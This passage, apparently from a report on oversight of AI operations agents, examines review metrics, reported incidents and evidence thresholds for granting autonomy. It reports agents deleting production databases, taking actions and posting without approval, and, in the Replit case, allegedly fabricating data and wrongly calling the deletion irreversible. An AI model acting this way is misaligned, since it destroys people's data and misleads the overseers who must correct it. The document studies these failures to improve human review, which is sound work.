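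The override rate that Malik proposes can't replace these figures. If engineers override 20% of an agent's decisions in spring and 5% in autumn, the agent may have improved or the engineers may have stopped checking them. The team can tell only by finding out which decisions were right.

Collecting the data requires two entries for each incident. When engineers act, the software should save the diagnosis they saw and whether they accepted, partly accepted or rejected it. After the incident, someone should establish and record the cause, preferably without seeing the agent's diagnosis. Otherwise a persuasive but wrong diagnosis could become the official cause, and the engineer who accepted it would appear to have been right.

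The time engineers spend checking an agent's work is hard to record, since a browser tab can be open without anyone reading it. A team could log when an engineer opens the evidence, reruns a query or approves an action, and afterwards ask the engineer roughly how long the checking took. It should also separate simple incidents from hard ones, because 30 seconds may be enough for a familiar alert but too little for a suspected leak.

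Small samples also make these measurements imprecise. In the example above, engineers accepted 6 of 20 wrong diagnoses, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 12% to 54%. A team with few incidents could combine several months of data, but the agent or its model may change in that time. The team could also replay old incidents with diagnoses it knows to be wrong, although engineers may check more carefully when no customers are waiting.

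A company could test whether the agent itself shortens incidents by introducing it to similar services in random order and comparing the services that have it with those still waiting. If the company also recorded engineers' decisions, it could see whether any gain in speed came with engineers accepting more wrong diagnoses.

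## Reported failures of operations agents and of their review

Averages from production don't show what happened in any single incident. Press reports, company statements and engineers' own accounts describe some failures in enough detail to examine what a person could have seen, when they could have seen it, and whether the agent waited for a decision. Most of these cases involve coding agents or general assistants with access to live systems, because companies have published few failures of agents built for incident response. Operations agents depend on the same controls that failed in these cases, such as permissions and approval gates.

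### Kiro and the AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to the system. Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Its account relied on four people familiar with the matter.

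Amazon confirmed the outage but called it brief and said no customer had asked about it. The company blamed a misconfigured role that allowed more than it should have. This fits employees' statements to the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them and did not require the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

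The main dispute is about the cause. Amazon says that AI was involved only by coincidence and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, whoever attempted it. But a person has to type the command that deletes an environment, which leaves a moment to reconsider. An agent that runs commands unprompted gives the engineer no such moment, so permissions that are tolerable for an engineer may be too broad for the engineer's agent.

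Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool, had been involved in a second, earlier disruption. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". It then published a statement calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if the earlier disruption affected only an internal system.

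An engineer could have checked the role before Kiro started, but it is less clear whether anyone could have stopped the deletion later. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default. Neither account establishes whether it did so this time or what a request would have shown. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests it didn't request authorisation.

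### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code. When he came back, the agent had deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

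Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. According to SFist (2025), he had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. This was an instruction to a language model, and the platform did not enforce it with an approval gate, so the agent ran the deletion without first submitting it to Lemkin for review.

His second problem was more like on-call work. The agent told him the data couldn't be recovered, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, as a Universidad de Alicante post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, notes. When an agent says a change is permanent, an engineer should therefore check the platform's documentation or call its support team before rebuilding anything.

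Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. The screenshots are good evidence that the agent wrote that it "panicked", but weak evidence of why it deleted the database, since a model can write a plausible but false confession just as it can write a plausible but false diagnosis.

Similar deletions followed in 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. That is too fast for anyone to read a command, understand it and stop it, so watching an agent work cannot replace a gate. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's production database after mistaking it for the test one. The developer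 had given it unlimited rights, and backups restored only part of the data. A gate would have helped here only if the request had named the target clearly enough for the developer to notice that it was the wrong database.

### Wrong advice that people carried out

An agent with no write access can still do harm if somebody follows its advice. Amazon's online shop had several outages within a week in early 2026. Amazon says that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI.

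The extent of AI's role is disputed. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report on an internal meeting's briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, this reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon denies introducing the approval rule described in the headline. It also says the cause of the one AI-related outage was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread too far.

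That last claim depends on which event one treats as the cause. Limits on the damage would have contained the mistake, and better advice might have prevented it. If the tool had cited the wiki page and the date of its last edit, the engineer could have seen in seconds that the advice needed checking against the live system.

Meta had a comparable incident in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without approval, although the answer was meant only for the engineer, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong. For almost two hours, employees could open company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating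 and told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).

Two people could have caught this error. The engineer who asked for the analysis would have read it first, but the agent published it before any review. The employee who made the change could have taken a minute to ask whether the engineer had checked the answer, but may have assumed so. The employee could also have taken a minute right after the change to check who could open the data, which might have shortened the exposure considerably.

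Advice of this kind can do net harm even when most of it is good. In Salter's *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (2026), the incident specialist Beth Adele Long says that bad AI predictions harm responders' performance much more than good ones improve it. She gives no figures, but if a wrong prediction did four times as much harm as a right one did good, an agent that was right 80% of the time would bring no net benefit. Long favours read-only access during incidents, because write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. The Amazon and Meta cases show that some risk remains even with read-only access.

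### Five kinds of review failure

The cases can be sorted by where review broke down. Meta's incident appears twice because it involved two separate failures.

| Failure | Case | What a person could have seen | Did anyone get to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval gate | Replit, July 2025 | Nothing before the deletion; the documented rollback afterwards | No |
| No approval gate | Meta, the agent's forum post | The answer, but only once it was public | No |
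| Permissions broader than the reviewer knew | Kiro, December 2025 | The role's permissions, before the agent started | Unclear; no second person had to approve |
| A wrong answer acted on by a person | Amazon's shop, early 2026 | The age of the wiki page, if the tool cited it | Yes, the engineer |
| A wrong answer acted on by a person | Meta, the change to data access | Whether anyone had checked the answer | Yes, the second employee |
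| A gate with too little information | No clear public case | – | – |
| Approval given without checking | No clear public case | – | – |

The last two rows are probably empty because press reports seldom include the approval request as the engineer saw it or a record of how long the engineer looked at it. An investigator would need both to fill these rows. The Kiro outage might belong in one of them if the tool did ask for authorisation.

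Both failures are plausible. The ARGUS report on the deleted image did not mention that the agent lacked access to AWS, and an approval request based on the report would have omitted this too. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents makes careless approvals likely in operations as well. Slides from a 2026 conference for reliability engineers, published by USENIX, state that human review "doesn't work" because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions, but they do not describe an incident in which this happened.

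Different kinds of failure need different remedies. Better evidence displays wouldn't have helped Lemkin, who never got a request, and narrower permissions for the agent wouldn't have stopped the Amazon engineer from following bad advice.

### Errors that engineers caught

A few engineers have also described how they catch agents' mistakes. Alex Palcuie works on the team at Anthropic that keeps Claude running, and he uses Claude to investigate its own outages. In his 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he describes an error of Claude's he has corrected six or seven times.

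When Claude answers a prompt, its servers store intermediate results in a KV cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double when errors appear. Claude attributes this to higher demand and recommends more servers, but the lost cache caused the extra work. The first query in the shop's investigation was ambiguous in the same way.

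Palcuie catches the error because he has seen this outage many times. He thinks a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation. A note in the agent's instructions fixes this case, but he expects the agent to keep confusing correlation with cause in others. His account is one engineer's recollection and gives no counts, though he had little reason to exaggerate the failings of his employer's product.

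In the same talk, Palcuie describes an incident that he would have misjudged. On New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 began returning server errors. The agent traced them to a fault in the image-handling code, then noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, all from a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, most of them still unused. The agent concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors, filed a bug and not called in the team that handles account abuse. A reviewer who stopped the agent once it found the bug would have missed the more important problem.

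*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the AWS team that runs the service behind Kiro. The agent has read-only access by default and links each claim to the query behind it. One outdated line in a document misled it in several tickets before a person noticed. The same sort of error was behind the outage in Amazon's shop, but here the agent could only write on the tickets, and people decided what to do next.

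The team stores each correction for future sessions and has the agent fix the document that misled it, because correcting those tickets one by one would have left the outdated line in place to mislead the next investigation. This process has also failed. At one point it accepted whatever text was waiting, including raw ticket comments, as "lessons", so someone has to review the corrections as well.

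### What case reports cannot show

Case reports can't establish how often agents fail. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits from a long list. The larger problem is that the total number of agent actions is missing, since 188 cases would be alarming among 10,000 actions but reassuring among 100 million. The selection is also uneven, because a deleted database is more likely to make the news than a wrong diagnosis that wastes 40 minutes.

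The records of these failures contain errors. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data. Mallett's article wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor. The AI Incident Database, in *Incident 1442* (2026), dates the Kiro outage to 15 December, a date its editor marks as approximate. The entry lists five reports, but three retell the Financial Times' story and another is Amazon's reply, so they shouldn't count as five independent confirmations.

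Palcuie finds that Claude writes readable, convincing internal incident reviews but jumps to a single root cause. His team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat the document as official until someone has resolved every to-do.

Readers of a case report also know how it ended, so "Delete and recreate the environment" looks to them like an obvious warning. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild environments, usually without problems. To see the risk at the time, a reviewer would have needed to know that customers depended on this one.

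Errors that review prevents are the hardest to count. If an engineer rejects a request to roll back a shop's payment service because the request names the wrong servers, there is no outage to report, and the ticket looks like any other. Somarouthu gives one of the few hints about scale, reporting "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs". That could mean 200 corrections in 9,000 runs (about one in 45) or 900 in 2,000 (nearly one in two). The corrections may also have ranged from changes in wording to fixes that prevented an outage.

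## How much evidence justifies less review

Suppose an operations agent has proposed 60 payment rollbacks, engineers have approved all of them, and nothing has visibly gone wrong. The team now wants the agent to do the next one without waking an engineer to approve it. Whether that is sensible depends on how carefully the team checked the results, how similar the 60 cases were, and how much damage a bad rollback could do.

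### Evidence grades and the audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for a system separately from its authority, which lets a team compare the two.

| Grade | Setting | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested design | Only that the design is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including injected faults | Accuracy compared with other systems, but not behaviour on natural failures |
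| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | A user study, a shadow run or a deployment | That people use the system, but not that outcomes improved |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | The effect on recovery, including harmful side effects |

A grade applies only to the part that somebody tested. If a company deploys an agent's log collector but tests the diagnoses only on past incidents, the diagnoses stay at E2.

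The survey's audit covers 22 systems built on language models and classifies each by the strongest authority it exercised in its tests.

| Authority | Systems | With E3 evidence | With E4 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, advises | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| L2, investigates without making changes | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| L3, acts after approval | 0 | – | – |
| L4, acts alone within set bounds | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nissist and STRATUS are the two systems with write access. Nissist is classed as acting alone because it runs every step its software supports and passes the rest to engineers. The evidence for Nissist is the user study with 20 engineers, while STRATUS has only benchmark results. Nobody has published results from a controlled study of either system in production.

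The empty L3 row is also a problem, because supervised operation is the safest setting for collecting evidence about outcomes. The agent's actions take effect, but a person can stop each one. AWS and Microsoft now sell agents that work this way, so they are well placed to run the missing comparisons.

### Narya's result in a narrow task

The only E4 result in the survey predates language-model agents. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a Microsoft system that predicts when a physical server in Azure is about to fail. Narya then tries to protect the virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) on that server. Narya can choose only from a short list of plans, such as moving the virtual machines elsewhere, restarting the server's operating system or doing nothing.

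Narya compares these plans on live servers:

1. It assigns servers with the same warning to different plans at random.
2. It counts customer interruptions for 10 to 30 days.
3. If one plan causes significantly fewer interruptions, Narya adopts it for all such servers.
4. It keeps counting, and runs a new experiment if interruptions rise.

A later version shifts servers gradually towards the better plan instead of waiting for a final result.

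Narya had been in production for 15 months when Microsoft published the results. Across nine experiments in March 2020, it reduced interruptions from the targeted failures by an estimated 26% compared with the old fixed rules. Always choosing the best plan would have reduced them by 35%. Over the first eight months of 2020, the monthly reduction varied between about 20% and 40%.

Random assignment makes this evidence much stronger than the before-and-after figures for today's agents. It also exposed mistakes that experts had missed. For example, restarting the operating system had worked in a few offline tests, so Microsoft tried it on 51 live servers with a disk fault. It failed on all of them because they didn't meet the conditions for such a restart.

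The task is also unusually easy to measure. Narya handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day, its plans are fixed, and software can count the interruptions. An on-call agent may see ten payment incidents a month, each slightly different. *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes Microsoft's successor to Narya, which has run since 2024. The paper reports a further cut of more than 36% in reboots, but the new system is still fairly narrow, mainly covering hardware such as solid-state drives.

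### How many clean cases are enough

Medicine has a simple formula for records without failures. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presents it as something every surgeon should know.

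The team's 60 clean rollbacks are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%, and lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300. The exact formula, which Quality Digest gives for testing manufactured goods, is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of cases needed with no failures, *C* is the confidence and *R* is the success rate. At 95% confidence, it gives 59 cases for the 5% bound and 299 for the 1% bound. If one case fails, the team needs about 95 cases for 5% and 475 for 1%.

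The bound needs to be lower when a wrong action would do more harm. The earlier rule for when to check also gives the failure rate below which review takes more time than it saves. The table keeps the earlier assumption that review catches 70% of wrong actions, and its other figures are invented.

| A wrong action loses | Review costs | Acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed | Time at ten cases a month |
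|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 18% | 16 | Under 2 months |
| 4 hours | 20 minutes, because the engineer is asleep | 12% | 24 | 2½ months |
| 4 hours | 5 minutes | 3% | 100 | 10 months |
| 40 hours | 5 minutes | 0.3% | About 1,000 | Over 8 years |

A small team can therefore justify automating a harmless restart fairly quickly, but it will never collect enough cases to justify automating an action that could set the team back a week. It has to limit the damage such an action can do or keep the approval gate.

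The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If one bad release caused 40 of the 60 rollbacks, the team has learned little more from those 40 than from one. The same problem arose in Narya because some servers triggered several warnings, so its designers gave each server the same plan throughout an experiment.

Clean cases must also match the action and the type of fault. Suppose an agent has 300 clean actions, of which 270 are restarts and 30 are rollbacks. The bound is 1% overall but 10% for rollbacks. If only five of those rollbacks were for slow leaks, the exact bound for those five is 45%. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* likewise applies the rule separately to patients of different ages and genders.

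### Why approvals are weak evidence

How much a clean record proves depends on how thoroughly the team looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask the same about researchers when a trial reports no harm. If a team's checks detect only half of the bad outcomes, the failure rate after 60 apparently clean cases could be as high as 10%, compared with 5% if the checks detected all of them.

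Approvals are a particularly poor check on an agent's reliability. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, the rate in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands. If the reviewers never reject a good action, they have about a 66% chance of approving 60 actions in a row, so such a run barely distinguishes this agent from a perfect one. If someone instead checked every outcome reliably, the chance of 60 clean results would be under 5%.

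Microsoft's advice for Azure SRE Agent has this weakness. It suggests switching a trigger to Autonomous if engineers are "always approving" its actions after two to four weeks. At ten payment incidents a month, that is five to ten cases. Even if engineers checked every outcome and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 45% after five cases and 26% after ten. The advice may be reasonable for restarting a test server. For a production rollback, a better record would contain the agent's proposal, the engineer's own choice, and the state of the service a day later.

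### Old records and changed systems

An agent's clean record is evidence about one version of the agent on one version of a service. Levy and colleagues explain how an update can make a good rule harmful. A processor that slows down may be about to fail, so it makes sense to move customers off that server. If a later update slows healthy processors to save energy, the same rule will disrupt customers unnecessarily.

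In one of Narya's experiments, doing nothing about a storage timeout at first looked slightly better than moving the virtual machines, but by late March 2020 moving them was consistently better. Microsoft didn't know what had changed. Narya could detect the change because it keeps trying each permitted plan on some servers. It does this 10% of the time when it flags fewer than 100 servers a day, and 5% when it flags more. It also gives older observations less weight, so they count for almost nothing after three months.

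Discounting old evidence is practical for a team that handles hundreds of cases a day. If a team with ten cases a month halved the weight of its record every month, the weighted total would never exceed 20 cases, and the bound would never fall below about 15%. After a model upgrade, such a team would do better to replay its old incidents with the new model, then ask engineers to approve the first few live actions again.

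### From shadow running to acting alone

Zhao and colleagues arrange test settings on an "evaluation ladder" and say nobody should claim more than the highest rung tested supports. Their adoption path adds a stage of supervised action before the agent acts alone. For the payment rollback, the steps would look like this.

| Step | What the team does | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Static data | Scores diagnoses on a fixed set of known faults | How the agent chooses queries in a live investigation |
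| Replay | Compares the agent with simple rules and engineers' timelines on past payment incidents | How it copes without hindsight |
| Sandbox | Lets it roll back a test copy of the service | Whether production behaves the same way |
| Shadow mode | Lets it investigate live alerts and record what it would do | What its action would have caused |
| Supervised action | Approves each rollback and checks the result | What happens when nobody is watching |
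| Canary | Lets it act alone on two of the 20 payment servers | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| Bounded autonomy | Lets it roll back the payment service within set limits | How it handles cases outside those limits |

In shadow mode, the engineer should work without seeing the agent's proposal, so that any agreement is independent. Even so, people and software can independently agree on an action that doesn't work, as Narya's 51 failed restarts show.

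The first action a team promotes should be frequent, easy to reverse and automatically testable. Before each promotion, Zhao and colleagues would have reviewers answer six questions:

- Which systems and time ranges support each of the agent's claims?
- Which tools can the agent call?
- Which of those calls change something?
- How does the agent express uncertainty or decline to answer?
- What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback?
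- Which rung of the ladder supports the authority requested?

Teams should reduce review for individual actions rather than for the whole agent. Zhao and colleagues expect agents to gain authority through many narrow permissions rather than by becoming one general operator. Azure SRE Agent partly allows this, since customers set its mode for each incident plan or scheduled task. Microsoft also recommends granting write access to a single resource before extending it to a group. The shop could let the agent restart the payment service without approval but still have an engineer approve rollbacks.

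*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a coding agent, reports a similar preference among programmers. The same person may want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others. The paper says software should enforce the difference instead of relying on the model to interpret it.

### Sampling and demotion

Once an agent acts alone, engineers no longer see each decision, so they have to look for failures deliberately. Software can check every action for simple problems, such as a payment queue that is still growing. An engineer can then read a random sample for problems that software misses, such as an unnecessary rollback. Small samples give weak assurance. If engineers read 30 of 300 automatic actions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 10%.

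Published rules for reducing an agent's authority are less common than advice on increasing it. Microsoft's page on run modes explains when to switch a trigger to Autonomous but not when to switch it back. Other systems and proposals have clearer rules.

| System or proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session | A person approves actions again |
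| Narya | Interruptions rise significantly under the chosen plan | A new experiment compares the plans |
| Narya | Too few observations | The system ignores its learned preference and uses default probabilities |
| Zhao and colleagues | More unsupported actions, or a change in the available telemetry | The agent returns to shadow mode until replay and canary tests justify promotion again |

Actions that the classifier recognises as dangerous trigger the rule Anthropic describes for Claude Code, but a series of permitted but useless restarts would not. Zhao and colleagues therefore also suggest monitoring how often engineers override the agent, how often they reverse its changes, and how often it meets incidents outside its approved limits.

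A team also has to decide how many failures it will tolerate before it requires approval again. If a 5% failure rate is acceptable, an agent failing at exactly that rate would still fail two or more times in ten actions about 9% of the time, and three or more times about 1% of the time. The team should probably restore approval after the second failure. Waiting for the third would avoid most false alarms, but demoting an agent by mistake only adds some approvals. If the action could delete customer data, one failure is enough to restore approval.

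### How users relax review in practice

People often review an agent's work less without formally promoting the agent. The best data concern coding agents, whose users work at their desks and can usually undo a mistake more easily than an on-call engineer can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code.

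| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without any approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may simply result from approving fewer actions individually, since a user who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one without interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early.

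The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same figures under a heading that said experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Not all interruptions are safety checks. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped.

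Survey evidence is less reassuring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how closely they review the generated code and the actions an agent asks to take. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

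Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't add more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve actions less carefully. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

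How much autonomy developers gave also depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. On an on-call rota, the same agent's permissions might therefore change with the engineer on duty, even if the risk is the same. A shared policy for each action would prevent this.

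Permissions can also grow without anyone reviewing them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those users had a rule broad enough to permit almost any command. An operations team should give such rules an expiry date, so that one added on a busy night doesn't become permanent.

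### Arguments for and against faster autonomy

Supporters of faster autonomy point out that waiting for people harms customers. In one case that Levy and colleagues describe, software predicted a 70% chance that a server would fail, but nobody acted on the warning. The server failed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline for more than an hour. Early action might have prevented the outage. But about 20% of Narya's predictions were false, so the argument is much stronger for precautions that cause little disruption, such as moving a virtual machine with only a brief pause, than for a rollback that might leave recent orders unreadable.

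Another argument for less review is that tired reviewers provide little protection. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The programmer Simon Willison says auto mode is better than constant prompts but still lets some dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. Reviewer fatigue is therefore a reason to remove prompts only for harmless actions.

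Supporters can also object that an agent can't build the record of acting well that cautious teams require unless they let it act. Teams can largely solve this problem with supervised action and canaries, which produce real outcomes while limiting the damage. Neither method shows how an agent behaves at full scale with nobody watching, so moving to that stage still carries some risk.

The strongest argument for caution is that short records can't rule out rare disasters. Engineers can't prove a failure rate of 0.3% for their own rollbacks either, but there is more reason to demand it of an agent, because it can repeat a mistake on every service within minutes, while an engineer usually makes it once. Narya had a related problem when outdated rules wrongly flagged many servers in a short time. Microsoft limits how many servers Narya can take out of use at once, and a similar cap would suit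 the shop. If the agent could roll back only one service an hour without approval, a bad rule would reach one service before an engineer had a chance to stop it.
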